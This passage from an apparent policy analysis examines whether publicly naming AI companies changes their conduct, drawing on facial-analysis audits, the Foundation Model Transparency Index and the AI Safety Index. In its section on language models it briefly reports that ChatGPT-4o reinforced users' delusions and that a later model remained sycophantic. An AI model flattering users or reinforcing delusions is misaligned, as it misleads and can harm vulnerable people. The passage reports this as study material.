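Five cases are too few to establish how much each condition matters, and some of these entries are judgement calls. But a simple measure clearly isn't enough, because surgical results and emissions targets were both easy to understand. Official involvement isn't enough either, since state governments published the surgeons' report cards.

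The evidence is strongest that disclosure needs an audience that can act on it, because Johnson could compare the same policy in places with strong and weak unions. With restaurant grades, it helped that diners could see the grade and choose another restaurant. The workers in Johnson's study didn't necessarily have to leave their jobs, because being able to make trouble for their employer was enough.

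Regulators helped most by collecting the evidence. OSHA and Los Angeles County sent in inspectors, and publicity only spread what the inspectors had found. No regulator collected evidence on the emissions targets. Companies decided whether to report the outcome, and many didn't.

A measure is hard to game when the easiest way to improve it is to fix the underlying problem. An employer who wants fewer safety violations mostly has to remove hazards, but a surgeon can lower their death rate by choosing healthier patients.

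The cost of improving probably matters too, as Chatterji and Toffel expected. Cleaning a kitchen costs much less than losing customers, but none of these studies looked at companies that were asked to stop selling their main product for six months.

### How AI developers compare

AI companies already receive letter grades, but it is hard to say what an AI safety grade should measure. Phillip Leslie doubted that restaurant-style grades would work for American health insurers, because some customers want the lowest cost and others want the best care at any price. He also expected insurers to optimize for whatever criteria the graders chose (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). AI raters face both problems. A business buying a customer-service chatbot wants to know whether it will insult people, which has little to do with whether the developer could stop a foreign government from stealing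 the model. It is much easier to judge whether a company published a promised document on time, but the company can meet that standard with a document that says very little.

Customers can often switch between AI systems easily, but they have less reason to than diners do, because diners are the ones who get food poisoning. If a criminal uses an AI model to attack a hospital, the victims may never have paid the developer anything, and the paying customers may have been happy with the product.

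Employees are a closer match to the audience in Johnson's study. AI researchers are scarce, which gives them some of the bargaining power that unions gave the workers near OSHA's targets. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) mentions workers at Google and Starbucks who used social media to publicise their employers' bad practices, and suggests studying such publicity where local news is weak. Johnson's results do not establish that such publicity would work. They also point to a limit, because OSHA's publicity warned workers about dangers to themselves, while AI staff would mostly be acting for other people.

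AI compares least favorably with these other industries on independent evidence. Campaigners who rate AI companies rely mainly on documents the companies wrote, much as Lu and colleagues had to use sustainability reports. California's law should make it harder for a promise to disappear as Finnair's did, but a published safety framework still gives outsiders less information than an inspector's count of the company's failures. Public reports from the White House accord's auditors would be closer to such a count.

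AI developers also have many ways to game what outsiders measure. A company that chooses its own tests can leave out any it expects to fail, much as a surgeon can turn away a risky patient. It could also use its most dangerous model only internally, where a promise to publish a report with every public release wouldn't apply. Raters can reduce this problem by choosing the tests themselves and giving no credit for missing results.

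Even if a campaign met every condition, these studies cannot show how differences between the AI industry and the industries they covered would affect it. One difference is that only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, while Johnson's estimate came from 482 local groups of workplaces. Publicity about one employer also alerted others that OSHA might embarrass them next, a risk they may not have known about. The leading AI companies already know that people are watching them, so one more critical story may teach them little. But they also watch each other closely, and the Sharkey and Bromley result suggests that rating all of them together could add to the pressure.

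AI products also change too fast to be graded the way restaurants are. A kitchen that passed inspection in March is usually much the same in June, but a company may replace an AI model before a rater finishes assessing it. Raters can instead grade the company's policies, which tend to last longer than any one model, but then they are no longer measuring what the company does.

The hardest problem is telling whether anyone is safer. Salmonella is common and has decades of hospital records, yet economists couldn't agree on whether restaurant grades had cut hospital admissions by a fifth. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho and colleagues explained that a few outbreaks cause most of the admissions, so better-designed studies could miss even a large effect. The AI disasters that campaigners most want to prevent are rarer, and some have never happened. Even if a scorecard halved the risk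 of one, the accident statistics might not change for years.

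## What happened when faulty AI products were named

Facial-analysis software is much easier to check than a company's precautions against a disaster. In 2017 anyone could get access to the main products, feed them photographs and count the mistakes. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did so and named the companies whose products did badly. A year later Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test and added two companies. This allowed a comparison, rare in AI, between companies that had been named in the first audit and companies that had not. The audits also measured practice, because the researchers tested the actual products.

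### The audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software that guessed from a photograph whether a person was male or female. The software came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is called Face++. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in one US government set. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a standard six-point scale. About 270 of the members were darker-skinned women.

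None of the products got more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men wrong. For darker-skinned women, the error rate was 20.8% for Microsoft, 34.5% for Face++ and 34.7% for IBM, compared with 50% for random guessing. A single accuracy figure would have hidden the problem, since even IBM's software was right about 88% of the time overall. The gap also appeared among the South African portraits, which were as sharp as the European ones, so poor photographs from the African parliaments can't fully explain it.

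The auditors released their results much as security researchers disclose a software flaw. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a draft without their names. The New York Times published the results with the names on 9 February 2018. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) argue that naming several competitors together increases the pressure on them, because none wants to be the one that didn't fix its product.

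### The re-test

In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same portraits through the three products again, along with software from Amazon and a small company called Kairos. They had not given any company the portraits.

| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, 2018 | Overall error, 2017 | Same, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (named) | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Face++ (named) | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
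| IBM (named) | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Kairos (unnamed) | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon (unnamed) | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies released new versions after the private notice, IBM in 66 days, Microsoft in 189 and Face++ in 190. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, misclassified many darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

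On a replica of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, which left out many of the hard cases. Some customers might reasonably use only those answers, but the figure couldn't be compared with the original 34.7%.

### How much the audit explains

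Nobody had run this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so it isn't clear how much they had changed by the re-test. Their overall error rates in 2018, 8.66% and 6.60%, were close to the named companies' rates a year earlier (12.1%, 9.9% and 6.2%). They may not have improved while the named companies did, or they may have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point.

That second explanation is unlikely. The named companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell by an average of 22.5 points. To have improved that much, Amazon would have had to start at about 54%, which is worse than random guessing. Even to match IBM's improvement, the smallest among the named companies, Amazon would have had to start at 49% and Kairos at 40%. Both figures are well above IBM's 34.7% in 2017, the highest error rate of any named company for this group.

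This makes it likely that the named companies improved faster, but not that naming them was the reason. The comparison group had only two companies, and Raji and Buolamwini did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, and any improvement it made in response would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

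IBM provides the weakest evidence that naming faulty products had an effect. Ruchir Puri, the chief architect of its Watson system, said in MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that IBM had been working on its new model for eight or nine months and that the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper. That would put the start of the work around the middle of 2017, about six months before the auditors contacted IBM. IBM had an obvious reason to say it was already fixing an embarrassing fault, but the model Puri described used half a million images and a different neural network, which would have been a lot to put together in 66 days. He also said IBM had addressed Buolamwini's questions directly, including her benchmark, so the audit may still have influenced how IBM tested the model and when it announced it.

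Microsoft also said in February 2018 that it had "already taken steps" to improve its accuracy, according to Business Standard (2018). It released the new version in June. In the announcement, it described collecting new training data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and linked to the Gender Shades project. Gebru had by then joined Microsoft's research arm, which may have given the findings a route into the company that most auditors don't have.

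Megvii improved the most, but a campaigner who judged companies by their public replies would have ranked it last. When Fortune (2018) covered Microsoft's update, Megvii had not commented publicly on whether it would respond to the audit. Raji and Buolamwini looked only at statements in English, so they may have missed a response in Chinese.

The follow-up study does not prove that the audits caused the companies' response, which is also the overall judgement in an introduction to the study in Communications of the ACM. At Microsoft, at least, the audit most plausibly sped up existing work and helped direct it better.

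According to SBS's *Amazon is pushing facial technology that a study says could be biased*, Buolamwini sent Amazon preliminary results about seven months before the follow-up study became news in January 2019. She got no reply, and a re-test a couple of months later found no improvement. Private notice had not been enough to get the product fixed by then, though Microsoft and Megvii had also needed more than two months.

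Amazon disputed the results once they were public. In *Thoughts on recent research paper and associated article on Amazon Rekognition*, Wood (2019), Amazon's general manager for AI, called the study misleading because it tested facial analysis, which describes a face, rather than facial recognition, which matches one face to another. VentureBeat reported that Amazon also said an updated version showed "no difference" in accuracy between ethnicities. If so, Amazon had fixed at least part of the problem after Buolamwini's letter but before anyone publicly named it.

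### Better at what the auditors tested

In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft's and Amazon's products again for *Saving Face* (2020), and added Clarifai's, which earlier audits had not covered. They used photographs of 80 celebrities and five tasks. Earlier audits had publicly tested the Microsoft and Amazon products on only one of these tasks, guessing gender. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between the groups each product handled best and worst.

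| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Guessing age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Finding the face | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Amazon's gender gap had been 31.37 points in August 2018. The two figures come from different sets of photographs, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the photographs alone are unlikely to explain such a large change. The new photographs also make it less likely that Microsoft had merely tuned its software to portraits of politicians.

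Microsoft and Amazon had much smaller gaps than Clarifai on gender, the one task that auditors had publicised, and somewhat smaller gaps on names, but larger gaps on age and smiles. If they simply had more money or better engineers, they should have had smaller gaps on most tasks. The uneven results are therefore evidence that the audits had an effect.

The same unevenness shows how narrow the effect was. Raji and colleagues suggest that audits may lead companies to reduce disparities only on the tasks that auditors test. The software had become better at guessing gender, so the companies hadn't gamed the measure as surgeons did when they avoided the sickest patients. But they seem to have done much less about problems that nobody had publicised.

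The age results are weaker evidence of neglect than they look. Nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they may have been wider in 2017. Guessing someone's age to within eight years is harder than choosing between two genders, and the average age of the groups in the photographs ranged from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men. Clarifai's smaller gap is also unimpressive, since it got only 55% of ages right overall.

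Guessing gender was also a poor stand-in for the uses that worried critics most. Wood's distinction between analysis and recognition was fair, but it also limits the value of the companies' improvements. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect, which a wrong guess about gender is much less likely to do.

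An auditor could make narrow fixes less rewarding by changing the tasks from year to year or keeping some of them secret. Rating a whole company on many criteria could also push it to improve more broadly, but it gives engineers a less precise fault to fix. Gender Shades was effective partly because a company could reproduce the failure, collect more photographs and check whether the error rate had fallen.

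### From repair to withdrawal

In January 2019, citing Buolamwini and Gebru, IBM released a million photographs intended to make facial recognition fairer. But it had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the photographers or the people in them, according to *The influential project that sparked the end of IBM’s facial recognition program* (Rivero, 2020). NBC revealed this in March. In September IBM quietly removed face detection from its public service, and in June 2020 it announced that it was leaving the facial recognition business.

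Rivero traces that decision partly to Gender Shades. But the announcement came more than two years after the audit and during mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon and Microsoft also announced limits on police use of their products that month. The protests explain the timing much better, although the audits had given the companies' critics a specific fault to point to.

Withdrawing a product from public sale also makes it harder to audit. IBM still had existing clients after September 2019, and Kairos put its software behind an expensive paywall after Raji and Buolamwini tested it. Raji and colleagues warn that outsiders may lose access to software that businesses still use.

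*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 algorithms that critics wanted gone, including chatbots, policing tools and software for allocating public benefits. Organisations had abandoned 24 of them. In a typical case, someone discovered the system or its harms, critics gathered and publicised evidence, and the owner argued with them before deciding what to do. Large audits were very effective where critics could run them, but they usually came with press coverage, political pressure or a lawsuit.

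Oregon's child welfare agency decided to drop a tool for predicting maltreatment two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. A US senator had contacted the agency straight after the story ran. Most owners that abandoned a system did so by choice, and cases that went through the courts took much longer. An algorithm in Arkansas had cut disabled people's home care, and the state gave it up after three years, once a court had ruled against it. In a similar case in Idaho, lawyers spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

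The kind of product also mattered. Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were dropped faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Standalone products such as chatbots were easier to drop than software that a bureaucracy had built its procedures around. Even a successful campaign might only move the problem elsewhere. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the crime-prediction software PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities.

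The researchers chose cases with enough public documentation to study, so the 24 out of 40 isn't a success rate. They also relied on public sources and suspect that some owners had undisclosed financial reasons.

### Language models

These findings are old by the standards of AI, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the design on language models by re-testing named and unnamed companies after a public audit. Researchers have done parts of it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-5 reinforced users' delusions less than ChatGPT-4o had, though it remained sycophantic. Because this compares two models from one company, it can't separate the effect of criticism from OpenAI's other reasons for changing its product.

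*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examines whether a fairness audit still describes a language model a year later. In the study, models decided whether to invest in a start-up based on pitches that differed only in the founder's name and university. The study does not address whether publishing an audit changes anything, but anyone who wanted to repeat the work of Raji and Buolamwini would also face the problem that the provider may have replaced or retired the model by the time of the re-test.

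Providers also change models without telling anyone, a problem that *Silent Updates* (2026) examines. An improvement after an audit might therefore come from an unrelated routine update. A better version of the 2018 study would test every company before naming any, re-test them all several times, and include some tasks that the published audit never mentioned. If the named companies improved mainly on the published tasks, a routine update would be a much less likely explanation.

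## What repeated scorecards of AI companies show

The facial-analysis audits tested products, but most scorecards of AI companies grade documents, which lets raters cover many more subjects and repeat the grading regularly. The Foundation Model Transparency Index and the AI Safety Index have each graded several of the same companies at least three times, so readers can check whether companies improved after a bad grade.

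### How the Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford and several other institutions publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, that developers build other products on. A company can score up to 100 points, one for each indicator it satisfies by disclosing information about its main model. In the first two editions, 32 indicators covered what went into the model (such as training data, human labour and computing power), 33 covered the model itself and 35 covered its distribution and use.

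Companies earn points for disclosing facts, whether or not the facts reflect well on them. For one indicator, a developer earns the point only by disclosing the wages it pays the people who prepare its training data, however high or low those wages are.

For the first edition, in October 2023, the researchers searched the internet for what ten companies had published. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed about 85% of the time and resolved their disagreements by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to contest their scores.

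The method changed in 2024. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 companies to write their own reports on the 100 indicators, which could include information they had never published. Fourteen submitted reports. After the initial scoring, the companies spent several weeks disputing individual scores by email and video call, and the researchers published the final reports with the companies' approval.

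Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) approached 23 companies for the next edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, but only seven submitted reports. The researchers wrote reports themselves for six others they thought too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the information | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |
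| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Lowest score | 12 | 33 | 14 |

### What companies disclosed when asked

The best evidence that the index had an effect is that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each in 2024. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its first model card for the model under review. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, revealed that it had trained its model on 1,024 Nvidia chips for 74 days and put the resulting emissions at the equivalent of 207 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

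This evidence largely avoids the problem of not knowing what companies would have disclosed without the index. The information wasn't public when the researchers asked for it, and it appeared in reports that companies wrote for the index or in documents they updated at the same time. Companies might have published some of it later anyway, but it is unlikely that 14 of them would have released 233 such items within a few months by coincidence.

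The new information raised the average company's score by 14.2 points. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 44, still 7 points higher than in 2023. Part of that difference may not reflect improvement, since the list of companies had changed and the 2023 searches may have been incomplete. In 2025, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their own searches for six companies, and it found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. The researchers who searched by hand in 2023 probably missed information too, which would have made that year's average of 37 too low.

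Counting the disclosures makes some of them look more impressive than they were. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and so couldn't detect text from GPT-4. Companies disclosed more new information about labour than about any other subject, largely because several said they hadn't used outside data workers.

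Companies also tended to disclose whatever was easiest. Twelve of the 14 described their models' risks, but only five earned the point for evaluating unintentional harms such as bias, and only four for evaluating deliberate misuse. The share of available points that companies earned for access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. Some companies told the researchers that they had the requested information but worried about lawsuits or trade secrets. Others had never collected it, or would have needed lawyers, engineers and executives to agree to its release. A bad grade might persuade a company to collect missing figures, but it is unlikely to persuade one to risk a copyright lawsuit.

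It is less clear that embarrassment led to the disclosures. The eight companies that had been graded in 2023 averaged only one point more than the six newcomers, which averaged 57.5. The gap should have been much larger if the earlier grades had shamed companies into being more open. This comparison is rough because the newcomers had no 2023 scores for comparison, all 14 companies had volunteered, and the newcomers may have prepared by reading the first edition. A larger share of the newcomers also let anyone download their models' weights, which tends to go with higher scores. Still, a detailed request from researchers who were about to publish the answers seems to have mattered more than a previous grade.

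Several developers also said they took part because customers wanted to know how transparent their products were. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study that shows how to get more evidence on motives. Kogen examined a 2018 ranking of 26 large technology companies' privacy and free-expression policies by reading the campaign's internal documents and interviewing people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies. Similar interviews about the AI scorecards would be more informative than another year of scores.

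### How much of the 2025 fall was real

Most of the fall from 58 to 41 came from a change in the list of companies, rather than from companies becoming less open. Nine companies appear in both editions, and six of them in all three.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
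| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The nine developers scored in both years averaged 55.3 in 2024 and 49.2 in 2025, a fall of 6 points, while the average for all developers fell by 17. The other 11 points arose because five developers averaging about 63 left the index and four averaging about 22 joined it. Those leaving included the group behind the open model StarCoder, which had the highest score in 2024, at 85. Those joining included xAI and the image company Midjourney, which scored 14 each.

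Even the 6-point fall is not a clean measure of openness, because Wan and colleagues rewrote most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine stayed the same. The researchers also raised the standard for some points. Previously, a company could earn a point by saying that its language model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities that it specifically trained the model to have.

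IBM and Writer nevertheless did much better on the harder test. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and nearly all its answers copy the format of the researchers' examples. Because the index tests transparency, answers that provide exactly what the researchers asked for are mostly what they want, though on a safety test such answers might look like gaming.

Mistral's score fell the most, and its fall is also the hardest to interpret. The company didn't submit a report in 2025, and companies that left the work to the researchers scored about half as much as those that wrote their own. Missing paperwork doesn't explain that whole gap, because companies that wrote reports also did better on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as a log of changes to the model. They averaged 4.6 points on those indicators, and the others averaged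 3.5. The model being graded also changed, from Mistral 7B in 2024, whose weights anyone could download, to Medium 3 in 2025, whose weights Mistral keeps private.

The drops in Meta's and OpenAI's scores are better evidence of a real retreat, because both companies submitted reports in both years. In 2024 Meta disclosed that it had trained its model on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it disclosed the type of chip but not the number, and it published no technical report for Llama 4. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named none in 2025. In 2024 it also described how it used human reviewers, automated detection and suspensions to enforce its usage policies, but the equivalent passage for its 2025 model covers little more than the model's ability to refuse to generate some images.

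Wan and colleagues offer these as examples and don't count every such case, so it isn't possible to say how much of Meta's 29-point fall reflects information it stopped disclosing. The falls of 2 to 6 points at Amazon, Anthropic and Google mean even less. In 2025, discussions after the initial marking raised companies' scores by an average of 9.7 points, so the effort a company puts into arguing its case can easily change its score by more than 2 to 6 points.

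The loss of cooperation may be more worrying than the scores. In 2024, 14 of 19 companies wrote reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did, and all seven had also written one the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company declined because it was too busy, and another because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses. Most of the new information in the 2024 index came from persuading companies to fill in a long questionnaire, which they can stop doing without breaking any promise.

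The companies that still cooperated disclosed some new information. Eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models' weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues say that some made those disclosures because of the index.

### Why the largest developers stay in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that it coordinates what they disclose. They suggest instead that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, a ranking can push the lowest scorers to improve, but only until they reach the middle.

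Amazon fits this explanation well. It came last in 2023 with 12 points, rose to 41 the following year and then stayed about the same. Meta fits it badly, since it had the highest score in 2023 but by 2025 had the lowest of the six companies graded every time. A company that cared mainly about avoiding an embarrassing rank would probably have done more to prevent that fall.

A simpler explanation is that the five companies have similar secrets and similar staff. They did worse than the other companies on data and computing power, where disclosure could help rivals or copyright lawyers, and slightly better on usage policies, which large legal and policy departments produce anyway. Google said that figures on computing power could give competitors an idea of its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting its competitive advantage for 27 of the 100 indicators. These companies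 could have ended up in the middle even if their executives had ignored the ranking.

A company's type of customer also seems to affect its score. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, and the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has a reason to ask where the training data came from, and it can switch to another supplier. Even so, Amazon was one of the four and scored only 39.

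### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute grades how responsibly companies handle the dangers of AI, although it also campaigns against much of what they are doing. Its *AI Safety Index* (Summer 2026) covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

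The institute's staff collect public documents, news reports and test results, and send the companies a survey. They give the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Each expert gives every company a letter grade in each domain the expert knows about. The institute averages the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

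The experts decide how much each indicator counts instead of applying fixed weights, so they can mark a company down heavily for one serious failing, which is hard to do with a checklist. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate a result or tell whether a low average reflects general agreement or one harsh reviewer. Companies can also only guess how much an improvement would raise their grade, whereas on the Transparency Index they know that each additional disclosure is worth one point.

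| Company | Grade, Winter 2025 | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The scores use the American scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and so on, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3. Anthropic's six domain grades were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+. Anyone who averages them gets a lower score than the one the institute published:

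(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The institute averages the domains' numerical scores, not their letter grades, and it seems to round down when it converts a score to a letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3) but is graded C+, and xAI's 0.65 is nearly a D- (0.7) but is graded F. If so, a domain graded C+ could have scored anything from 2.3 to just below 2.7. All nine companies' published scores are higher than the averages of their letter grades, which is consistent with always rounding down.

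Small differences between scores mean little. If one of four experts grading a domain is replaced by someone who marks a full letter lower, the domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by about 0.04, even if the company has changed nothing. One expert did join the panel in 2026. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is so close to the boundary between C and C+ that it appears as a C in the report's table and a C+ in its text.

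The top of the ranking depends less on how the domains are weighted. Anthropic leads in every domain except risk assessment, where OpenAI leads, so Anthropic would come first unless risk assessment counted for far more than everything else.

Eight companies appear in both the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and its Summer 2026 edition, and seven of them scored lower in the summer. Anthropic's score barely moved, from 2.67 to 2.66. DeepSeek's fell the most, from 1.02 to 0.47, and xAI's fell almost as far, from 1.17 to 0.65. Only Meta improved, from 1.10 to 1.32. It rose from sixth place to fourth, but only 0.07 points separated those places in the winter edition.

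The institute has kept its indicators fairly stable. In 2026 it added two, on serious incidents and military use, both in the domain of current harms. These additions don't explain the general decline, because four companies' grades in that domain rose and only two fell.

The top grade hasn't improved much since the first edition either. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that Anthropic led that edition with a C. The other five companies got a D+ or lower, and Meta failed.

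### Did the grades change anything?

Companies' participation in the index's survey is the effect easiest to attribute to the index, since the survey would not exist without it. In the December 2025 announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the participation of five companies a win for transparency. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies had answered. In 2026, five of nine answered: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI had stopped answering, so at least one of those five had not taken part in December.

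The institute gives companies credit for answering its questions, so getting answers is a modest achievement, but some answers contain information that the companies hadn't published. Google and Meta, for example, provided details of internal whistleblowing policies that outsiders can't read.

Disclosure can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its own use of a new model. It disclosed that the testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and the institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before such use. The criticism seems fair, but companies that disclosed nothing on the subject got no such recommendation and may have learned not to disclose such information.

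Whistleblowing policies offer a better test, because the Future of Life Institute had complained about a specific gap. According to its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was then the only company in the index that had published its full policy. OpenAI did so only after the press revealed that the company restricted what departing staff could say about it. By June 2026, Anthropic had published a policy too.

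The prospect of a better grade on the index may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy, but so may new rules. California's law protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires an anonymous internal channel for their concerns, so Anthropic would have needed a policy anyway. The law is a weaker explanation for why the policy is public. However, the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which Anthropic has signed, suggests making the policy available to staff by putting it on the company's website.

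A published policy also doesn't show that employees can safely complain. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4. None of the nine companies got any credit for measuring whether its system worked, such as by counting reports and cases of retaliation. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but the company had obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director, from promoting her memoir about Meta, with a $50,000 fine for each breach. The reviewers lowered Meta's governance grade because of cases like this, which a checklist of written policies would have missed.

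Meta got better grades in several domains, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, but a worse one for current harms. The reviewers credited it with more testing and a more detailed safety framework, and noticed a change of attitude after a leadership reshuffle. New managers could explain much of this, as could legal requirements, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The grades may have given Meta's staff a useful list of things to fix, but there is no evidence that they used them that way.

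Part of xAI's fall came from the scoring method, which counts answering the survey as an indicator and tends to give worse grades to companies that provide less evidence. xAI lost the most ground in governance, where it went from a D to an F, and in information sharing, where it went from a C- to a D. The reviewers also found more substantial problems, including gaps in its testing for dangerous abilities and a framework that didn't link a breach of its risk thresholds to a decision about releasing a model. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, which may have disrupted its dealings with outside raters, but whatever the reason, the D it received in December did not lead to better marks in June.

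The index has had less visible effect where its demands are harder to meet. Most risk thresholds in safety frameworks are still not numerical, a weakness the institute identified in earlier editions. The best grade for existential safety rose only from D to D+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the reviewers' finding that the four companies with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development at specified danger thresholds.

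### SaferAI and AI Lab Watch

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies on their published safety frameworks alone. Its criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it turns them into measurable thresholds, what it does to reduce them and who is responsible. Because of this narrow focus, a company can use the ratings to find which parts of its framework are missing, but it can also raise its rating by rewriting the document.

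SaferAI's ratings are not independent of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's criteria for the index's safety frameworks domain and draws on evidence SaferAI collected, although the institute's experts decide the grades. A company's poor results on both scorecards are therefore not two separate findings, because the same document could be missing from the evidence for both.

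AI Lab Watch had a broader scope. Its creator, Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated what the leading companies were doing to avert catastrophes, including whether they published useful safety research. The institute lists the site's most recent update as 15 September 2025. The last listed update to AI Safety Claims, his related site about companies' arguments that their models are safe, was two weeks earlier.

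An out-of-date scorecard may give a company credit for a promise it has since withdrawn, and none for tests it has since started. The institute still used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in 2026, but it had to add everything published after the last update and work by companies the site hadn't covered. Large companies have permanent staff to deal with their critics, so if a scorecard depends on one person, a company that dislikes it may only have to wait for that person to stop updating it.

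### What the scores measure

The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also can't distinguish a company that handles a risk badly from one that handles it well and publishes nothing. This may be a particular problem with Chinese companies, which have different regulators and face different expectations about voluntary public commitments. The institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese rules to help them allow for this, but the experts still have fewer documents from these companies to grade.

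The scores can also understate what companies disclose. Bommasani and colleagues count only public information, so a company gets no credit for showing its test results to a government or a customer. Some developers said they told their customers much more than they could publish.

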